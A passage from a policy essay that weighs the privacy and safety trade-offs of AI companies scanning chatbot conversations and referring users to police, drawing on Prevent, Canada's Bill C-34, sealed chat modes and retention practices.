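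Both studies measured reading and searching after news of government spying. Nobody appears to have measured whether people confide less in a chatbot once they learn that its maker refers users to the police. Surveys suggest that privacy concerns alone do not stop people from confiding. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of 300 American ChatGPT users called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as a close friend, parent or doctor. A respondent quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* talks to AI about "the ills I have done" because they fear people would be judgmental.

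This openness may depend partly on ignorance. Only 25% of the people DuckDuckGo surveyed knew that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. DuckDuckGo sells a more private chatbot service, so it benefits from alarming people. But if the figure is roughly right, most users have not had a reason to hold back. Some users who have thought about it are afraid. Women interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) feared that the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion or that the chatbot could flag them. One person in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) feared being reported for expressing political dissatisfaction.

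Reporting could still prevent more attacks than it causes companies to miss. Suppose that a good reply or a hand-off turns away a share r of the future attackers who reveal their intentions, and that referring them to the police stops a further share q. If the prospect of referral makes a share c of them go silent, a policy of referral prevents more attacks only when:

(1 − c) × (r + q) > r, which means c < q ÷ (r + q)

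If r is 2% and q is 8%, referral prevents more attacks unless more than 80% of these attackers go silent. If the assistant's reply works 5% of the time and the police add only one percentage point, the benefit disappears if 17% of them go silent. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the company refers every attacker who talks. It also counts only attacks. Far more users are desperate but no danger to anyone else. If ten million of them use a service and 2% stop confiding in it, 200,000 people lose whatever help a reply would have given them.

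Companies could measure the effect. OpenAI's and Anthropic's classifiers already look for distress and violence, so either company could compare daily totals of flagged chats before and after a widely reported arrest, in places where the arrest made the news and places where it did not. Neither would have to read any more chats than it does now.

### Police visits, records and charges

According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), the Florida woman who told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office is charged under a state law on written or electronic threats of mass shootings. A court appointed a public defender for her and set her arraignment for 2 November.

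That law covers threats that someone sends or posts in a way that lets another person view them, so a notebook in a drawer would not qualify. The woman says she used Claude as a diary, but a prosecutor could argue that her messages qualify because Anthropic's staff could read them. If that argument succeeded, the company's monitoring would help make private writing a crime. Her lawyer could answer that she never expected a human reader. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence.

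Americans could face such charges for angry words before chatbots existed. Insurance Journal's *‘Delay, Deny’* (2024) describes Briana Boston, a Florida woman whose health insurer had refused her claims. She told the company by phone, "Delay, deny, depose. You people are next," echoing words linked to the killing of another insurer's chief executive. Police charged her with threatening a mass shooting or terrorism, although she apologised and said she owned no guns. Boston at least spoke to a person, who could have been frightened, whereas the sheriff's deputies in the Claude case learned of the threat only because Anthropic told them.

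*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company might be right to pass on a conversation to prevent harm, but that the state should have to justify separately any use of it to punish the user for what he wrote. A referral now merges these two decisions. The paper proposes requiring a judge to approve any such use, on the model of American limits on using drug-treatment records in criminal cases. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of other crimes. Under this rule, deputies could have visited the Florida woman and asked about her gun without the messages leading automatically to a felony charge. In Zhou's case, prosecutors could still have relied on his repeated contact with his former girlfriend.

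Even a mistaken referral that ends without a charge can leave a record. The Metropolitan Police kept information about a boy referred to Prevent at age 11, although officers had closed the case without finding a concern. In 2020 the High Court in London ruled that continuing to keep it was unlawful. The boy won only because he had a lawyer and knew the record existed.

A police visit can itself be dangerous. Futurism reports readers' fears about sending heavily armed officers with little training in de-escalation to someone in a mental health crisis. It also asks how OpenAI would recognise a "swatter", someone who makes threats while impersonating another person so that police will raid that person's home. Because a company can see what was typed into an account but not who typed it, it should tell the police how sure it is of the user's identity and address.

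Much of this harm depends on what officers do when they arrive. A mental health worker and an officer who knock on the door to talk will do less damage than a raid, and requiring police to delete records of groundless reports limits the harm afterward. Some people are also safer because a company called the police. Zhou's former girlfriend did not know what he was telling ChatGPT, and she would never have found out if companies never made referrals.

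### The experience of Prevent

The Prevent duty has applied to British teachers, doctors and other public workers for more than ten years, so its record is useful evidence of who gets reported. In *This Is the Thought Police* (2023), Amnesty International called for the duty to be abolished. It argued that the grounds for referral are so vague that staff rely on gut feeling, which lets in stereotypes about Muslims. It also argued that fear of referral discourages people from expressing political and religious views. In *False Positives* (2020), the health charity Medact used figures it obtained from National Health Service trusts to estimate that those trusts referred Muslims at about eight times the rate of other people.

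The government says that Prevent covers every ideology, a referral is not a criminal sanction and Channel support is voluntary. An official review by William Shawcross in 2023 rejected the claim that Prevent targets Muslims and concluded that it was doing too little about Islamist extremism. Ministers accepted all his recommendations. Amnesty and other rights groups had boycotted the review because they did not consider Shawcross impartial.

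Medact compared referrals by religion, whereas the official figures are grouped by suspected ideology. In the year to March 2025, 21% of referrals concerned the extreme right and 10% Islamist extremism, which seems to support the government but doesn't show how many of those referred were Muslim. Muslims made up about 6.5% of the population of England and Wales in 2021. Islamist attackers have caused most deaths from terrorism in Britain since 2005, so even a programme that made no mistakes might refer Muslims at a higher rate than others.

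Fairness depends more on how often each group's referrals turn out to be groundless. The share of referrals that Channel panels adopted is a rough guide to this. It was somewhat lower for Islamist referrals than for extreme-right ones, as one would expect if staff referred Muslims on slightly weaker grounds. This is mild evidence, because the panels may have their own biases and many of the people they turned away needed some other help.

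Unlike a teacher, an AI company can hide a user's name, photograph and location from reviewers until they have judged the text. The text could still contain religious language or dialect, so the company would need to test how often its reviewers misread each. Prevent's critics have had to obtain data through freedom of information requests, and private companies are not subject to those.

### From killings to protest and abortion

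OpenAI's published safety model applies rules written in ordinary prose, so changing what such a system looks for can be as simple as rewriting a paragraph. A company or government that built one to find planned massacres could use it to find planned protests, undocumented immigrants or women seeking abortions.

This kind of widening has happened before. In 2008 Poole council in southern England followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. It used the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, a surveillance law that ministers had defended as a tool against serious crime and terrorism. In 2020 *The Guardian* revealed that regional counter-terrorism police had listed the climate group Extinction Rebellion in a guide to extremist ideologies for people who work with young people. The police withdrew the guide and called the listing an error of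 judgement.

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, gives two more examples. The American immigration agency ICE can search location data from hundreds of millions of phones without a warrant because a company sells it access to data that apps collected commercially. Declassified files show that the RCMP infiltrated and tried to disrupt lawful Indigenous organisations in the 1970s.

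Existing company policies leave room for similar changes. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Only OpenAI limits referral to risks to life or physical safety, and only if its safety notice takes priority over its privacy policy, which allows sharing with governments to protect property and for other purposes. Anthropic's policy covers serious harm "to any person or to property". Microsoft says it may report crimes against itself, its employees or its customers. None of the six companies has said which of its own documents prevails.

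The police can also ask the company for information about its users. The second part of Christakis's study of chatbot privacy, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), warns of "reverse-prompt" warrants, which would demand the identity of anyone who had typed a particular thing. Police in Denver used the equivalent for Google searches after an arson attack killed five people, and in 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court let prosecutors use the results. Few people would object to catching an arsonist this way, but a prosecutor in a state that bans abortion could use the same kind of warrant to find out who had asked about abortion pills. A company that keeps chats for longer exposes more of them to these warrants.

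A rule that limits referrals to violence offers less protection under an authoritarian government, because officials can describe almost any dissident as dangerous. Russia's Supreme Court, for example, has classed what it calls the "international LGBT movement" as extremist. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities account information that helped them identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed details of a censorship order abroad. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. None of the documents that Cheon and colleagues read gives different referral criteria for different countries. A company could refuse to make voluntary referrals to police forces that torture suspects or jail critics, but a woman in such a country whose former husband is planning to kill her would then lose a possible warning.

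These examples do not show that every system for finding attackers will spread to other uses. A tribunal ruled against Poole council in 2010, and Parliament later required councils to get a magistrate's approval and limited such surveillance mostly to more serious offences. That correction began when a family learned of the surveillance and complained. AI users would find it harder to complain, because none of the six companies says it tells people after referring them.

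### Passing on a confidence

Chatbots reply at any hour, seem patient and rarely show disapproval, which encourages people to say things they would not post publicly. If the company then gives those messages to the police, the user may feel betrayed even if the terms of service allowed it.

Cheon and colleagues explain the feeling with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The theory describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the conditions under which it is shared. Each setting has its own expectations about these, and a flow that breaks them can violate privacy even if no secret becomes public. A patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist but not with an employer. When an AI company refers a user to the police, both the recipient and the conditions change,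 because words the user shared to get an answer are now passed on so that the police can investigate the user.

Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, faced a dispute of this kind in January 2022. Politico reported that it had shared anonymised conversation data with Loris, a company it had founded to sell customer service software. The charity, which held a stake in Loris, argued that the data could not identify anyone and that texters had agreed to its terms. But people in a crisis seldom study terms of service, and few would have guessed that their messages might help a company handle customers' complaints. Within days the charity ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

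No one has shown that anyone was identified or harmed, or that police were involved. The public still objected because the charity had used the messages for something other than helping the people who sent them. An AI company that trained its advertising system on its users' crises would deserve the same reaction. Referral to prevent a killing is much better justified, and many therapists' patients accept a similar exception to confidentiality. But a therapist can explain the exception at the first session, while an assistant that asks "are you thinking of hurting someone?" without first saying who may read the answer is acting more like an undercover officer than a therapist.

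### The argument over Bill C-34

Canada's proposed law on chatbots has drawn most of these objections. Hannaford (2026) argues against it for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which wants Parliament to reject the whole bill, including its ban on social media accounts for children under 16. He says that a service that has to interrupt every dangerous conversation must scrutinise all conversations, and that Canadians who know this will avoid sensitive subjects. The police could also receive private messages that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. Canada's Supreme Court has ruled that police need a warrant for an internet subscriber's details even if the provider is willing to hand them over.

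Luke Neilson, a vice-president of the Justice Centre, adds in an opinion article for the Epoch Times that vague duties and heavy fines will push companies to report people who are no threat. This is plausible, since a mistaken police visit does the company little harm. But by Neilson's own account, a company must disclose its criteria for alerting the RCMP only if it has any, so the pressure to report is indirect.

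Hannaford also equates a model reading a message to answer it with a company watching its user, but a model could interrupt a chat and offer a counsellor without alerting anyone. His objection is stronger when applied to enforcement, because a company will want records of conversations to convince a regulator that it interrupts the right ones. Even a law that never mentions monitoring could then produce a large archive of people's worst moments. Parliament could reduce the pressure to keep records by letting companies use tests on simulated users to prove compliance.

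CIPPIC (2026) is more favourable. It notes that the bill meets one of its main demands by not requiring companies to search for harmful content. But it worries about what may follow, because the new Digital Safety Commission must write guidelines on notifying the RCMP, and a future review will consider whether to make reporting compulsory. CIPPIC wants reporting limited to serious harms that companies discover in the ordinary course of business, and never combined with a duty to search. The bill would require the Commission to consult the RCMP before issuing its referral guidelines. It should also require the Commission to consult the Privacy Commissioner, as it already does for guidelines on age checks.

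Supporters of public rules answer that companies already read flagged chats. Defeating the bill would leave OpenAI's executives to decide whom to report, as they did before Tumbler Ridge. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives similarly argues, about two other Canadian bills, that poorly regulated private data collection threatens privacy more than laws that at least operate in the open. In Europe, Tech Policy Press' *How the EU can stop AI chatbots from aiding violent attacks* recommends that the largest chatbots face the risk assessments that EU law requires of very large search engines. Better Internet for Kids (2026) records similar recommendations and cites the eight deaths in Canada as the consequence of OpenAI's failure to make a report.

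Failing to report does harm people, although nobody can show that a report would have saved those eight. The supporters of public rules have the better case on who should set the threshold, because a regulator's guideline can be challenged in court and in Parliament, unlike a company's internal criteria. The RCMP's history is a reason not to create a legal duty to search, but it doesn't justify preferring rules that nobody outside OpenAI has seen.

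### Chats that the company cannot read

The surest way to prevent misuse of a conversation is to keep the company from ever having a readable copy. On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to its assistant on WhatsApp. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, the model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot inspect. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that it does not save the conversations. Two months earlier, Christakis had proposed a similar "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health (*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, 2026).

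In a sealed chat, the assistant can still refuse practical help, ask what is wrong and show a helpline. No employee can read the chat, and there is little for a court to demand or a thief to steal. But the company cannot call anyone, whatever the user says. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an AI system if its maker cannot see what people asked. If the man accused of the Florida State University shooting had used a sealed chat, the public might never have learned that ChatGPT explained how to operate his gun three minutes before the shooting began.

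Models also make mistakes that a reviewer might have caught. Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which someone wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, and the model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no help. People planning an attack would also have good reason to choose the sealed mode. A company that offers this mode should therefore make the model stricter in it about weapons and targets, and test it thoroughly on simulated users before release, because the company won't be able to learn from real failures.

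Checking for talk of violence on the user's own device adds little privacy unless the assistant also runs there or the company can't read the chat. A small classifier on the device could detect such talk and suggest help without reporting anything to the company. But the strongest assistants run on companies' servers, so the text normally leaves the device anyway.

Someone could also repurpose on-device detection for surveillance. If a phone can show its owner a helpline, a later software update could make it report him instead. Apple announced in 2021 that it would scan photos on users' devices for child abuse images before the photos were uploaded to its cloud storage, but dropped the plan after security experts objected. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson et al., 2021) warned that such scanning creates serious security and privacy risks. On-device detection is a safeguard only if independent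 researchers can inspect the software and confirm that it sends no data off the device.

### Limits on staff and records

When a company keeps readable chats, it can separate the team that supports users from the team that enforces its rules. The support team would see a user's conversation only with his permission, and could pass it to the enforcement team only if someone's life seemed to be in danger. This would stop an offer of counselling from becoming a way to gather evidence. However, each team might have only part of the information, as the agencies that dealt with the Southport attacker did. A written rule for emergencies reduces that risk, provided it is narrow enough that staff do not use it routinely.

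Limits on how long providers keep chats protect users from old messages resurfacing. Christakis found that one provider may keep chats that staff have reviewed for up to three years after the user deletes them. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that another may keep flagged content for two years and its safety software's risk scores for seven. The scores are a particular problem because a user could still have a high one five years after the provider deleted the messages that would show whether it was right.

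Short retention limits also have drawbacks. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed people eight months after OpenAI banned her, and a company that deletes everything within 30 days cannot connect warnings that come months apart. It also can't investigate a complaint from someone it wrongly reported. A reasonable rule might be to delete dismissed flags and their scores within weeks, and to keep staff-escalated cases for a year under tighter access. Courts can override any promise to delete data. The second part of Christakis's study describes an order in a copyright case that required OpenAI to hand 20 million ChatGPT conversations to its opponents' lawyers, though almost none of the users had anything to do with the dispute.

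Human review prevents software from mistakenly sending the police to the home of a novelist who writes about violence. Cheon and colleagues treat it as essential before any referral, but of the six companies, only OpenAI stated in its documents that people make the decision. Review also means that a stranger reads something private, and reviewers can abuse their access. In 2022, an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia, which wanted information about its critics. A company can limit the danger by hiding names until a reviewer decides to escalate, recording who opens each chat, and requiring two people to approve a referral. A second reviewer costs little when there are only a few hundred referrals a quarter.

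### Rules, counts and appeals

Telling users the rules in advance prevents them from feeling betrayed, but it may also make them say less and help a careful attacker avoid attention. It would help attackers less than it seems, because Cheon and colleagues ask companies to publish the facts that decide a referral, such as a target, means, timing and preparation, not how their software works. Most people could already guess that naming a victim and a date is serious. The risk that users will say less is a stronger objection, but a company that avoids it by hiding the rules is relying on trust that users would not give if they understood the terms.

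The notice has to appear where people will see it. Christakis found that, of the five chatbots he studied, only Gemini warned users in the interface that a reviewer might see what they typed. An assistant could do better by briefly saying, before it asks about violence, that the chat is not confidential and that staff may contact the police if someone's life is in danger.

Published thresholds would stop a company from quietly widening its criteria. Cheon and colleagues propose limiting referrals to imminent, serious harm to an identifiable person, place or group. They allow an exception when the chat shows concrete preparation, such as obtaining a weapon, and a human reviewer has confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out. Their standard is stricter than OpenAI's rule, which does not require users to state a target, means or time. The Tumbler Ridge attacker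 might not have been referred under their standard, depending on what she wrote.

Referral counts show whether the company follows its thresholds. OpenAI's transparency page gives the number of government requests the company receives but not the number of people it reports on its own initiative, which it announced in a blog post. A useful table would break referrals down by country, type of threat and outcome. Small countries might have so few cases that a count could identify someone, but a company can group those countries by region.

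Users can appeal a referral only if they know it happened. Cheon and colleagues found that none of the six companies promises to tell users after reporting them, although five have a policy of telling them about government requests. Under Canadian privacy law, a business that discloses someone's personal information because of a life-threatening emergency must inform that person in writing without delay, though a separate exception for suspected crimes doesn't require notice. Immediate notice could be dangerous if it prompted a violent man to act or revealed that his former girlfriend had gone to the police. The company could wait until the danger has passed and have an outside body approve any longer delay.

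An appeal could restore an account, correct a false record and require the company to tell the police that it made a mistake, although it cannot undo an arrest. An innocent person may badly need these remedies if a file describes him as a possible killer.

Outside auditors could estimate how many alarms are false and whether some groups suffer more of them, which no single user can see. They might take random samples of referred, dismissed and never-flagged cases and judge them without knowing the company's decision. More strangers would then read private chats, but a few thousand conversations with names removed would probably be enough, which is a small intrusion compared with what the classifiers do every day.

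### Which of the five responses are surveillance

A response counts as surveillance if it depends on routine monitoring aimed at identifiable individuals. A response can meet this definition and still be acceptable to the person it affects, because the definition does not depend on consent.

| Response | Surveillance? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in the chat | No, if the company keeps no risk record | Storing warning signs or scores with the account |
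| Hand-off to a service | No, if the user decides what to share | Sending a summary or name without permission |
| Advice to a bystander | No | Building a record of the person described |
| Alert to a chosen contact or parent | Yes, though adults can consent to it | Sending a message only when the user asks for it |
| Police referral after scanning | Yes | Acting only on a report from another person |

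Replying to a user is not surveillance, because he addressed his words to the model and answering them requires no further observation. OpenAI's safety summaries bring ChatGPT's replies closer to surveillance, and probably make them surveillance, because a stored note about past danger changes how the model treats that user later. The limits on keeping and using these notes make the monitoring milder but don't change its nature. A company could avoid the problem by asking the user whether he wants the assistant to remember a crisis.

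A displayed helpline number passes for the same reason as an ordinary reply. A warm hand-off to a counsellor also passes, provided the user has read the summary and agreed to send it. Advice to a worried sister passes as long as the company treats what she says about her brother as part of her question. It would fail if the company searched for the brother's account to check what she had said, which a reviewer might be tempted to do.

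Trusted Contact meets the definition of surveillance because software has to monitor the user's chats to decide when to send an alert. An adult who sets it up has agreed to be watched for a purpose he understands, as a heart patient might agree to wear a monitor, but a teenager with a linked account may not have agreed freely. An assistant could offer something similar without monitoring by asking a frightened man whether he would like to message his brother now and helping him write the message.

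Police referral as OpenAI and Anthropic practise it is surveillance, because software examines the chats of people nobody suspects and the process ends with a judgement about one of them. Human review, deletion limits, published thresholds and audits make it more accurate and easier to challenge, but it is still surveillance. If a company referred users only after another person had reported a threat, it would not need to monitor everyone. But it would have missed Zhou's messages unless his former girlfriend had somehow learned of them.

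On most services, users cannot choose the milder responses without accepting the stronger ones, because the same scanning covers every chat. A company could separate them by offering a sealed mode for people who want to talk about violent or suicidal thoughts. In that mode, the assistant would offer a counsellor and help the user contact someone he trusts. It would say at the start that no one at the company can read the chat or send help. The ordinary mode would keep its monitoring and published rules. Some attackers would choose the sealed mode, and the company would never find out about them. Some people who would otherwise tell nobody might also use it, and nobody yet knows which group would be larger.
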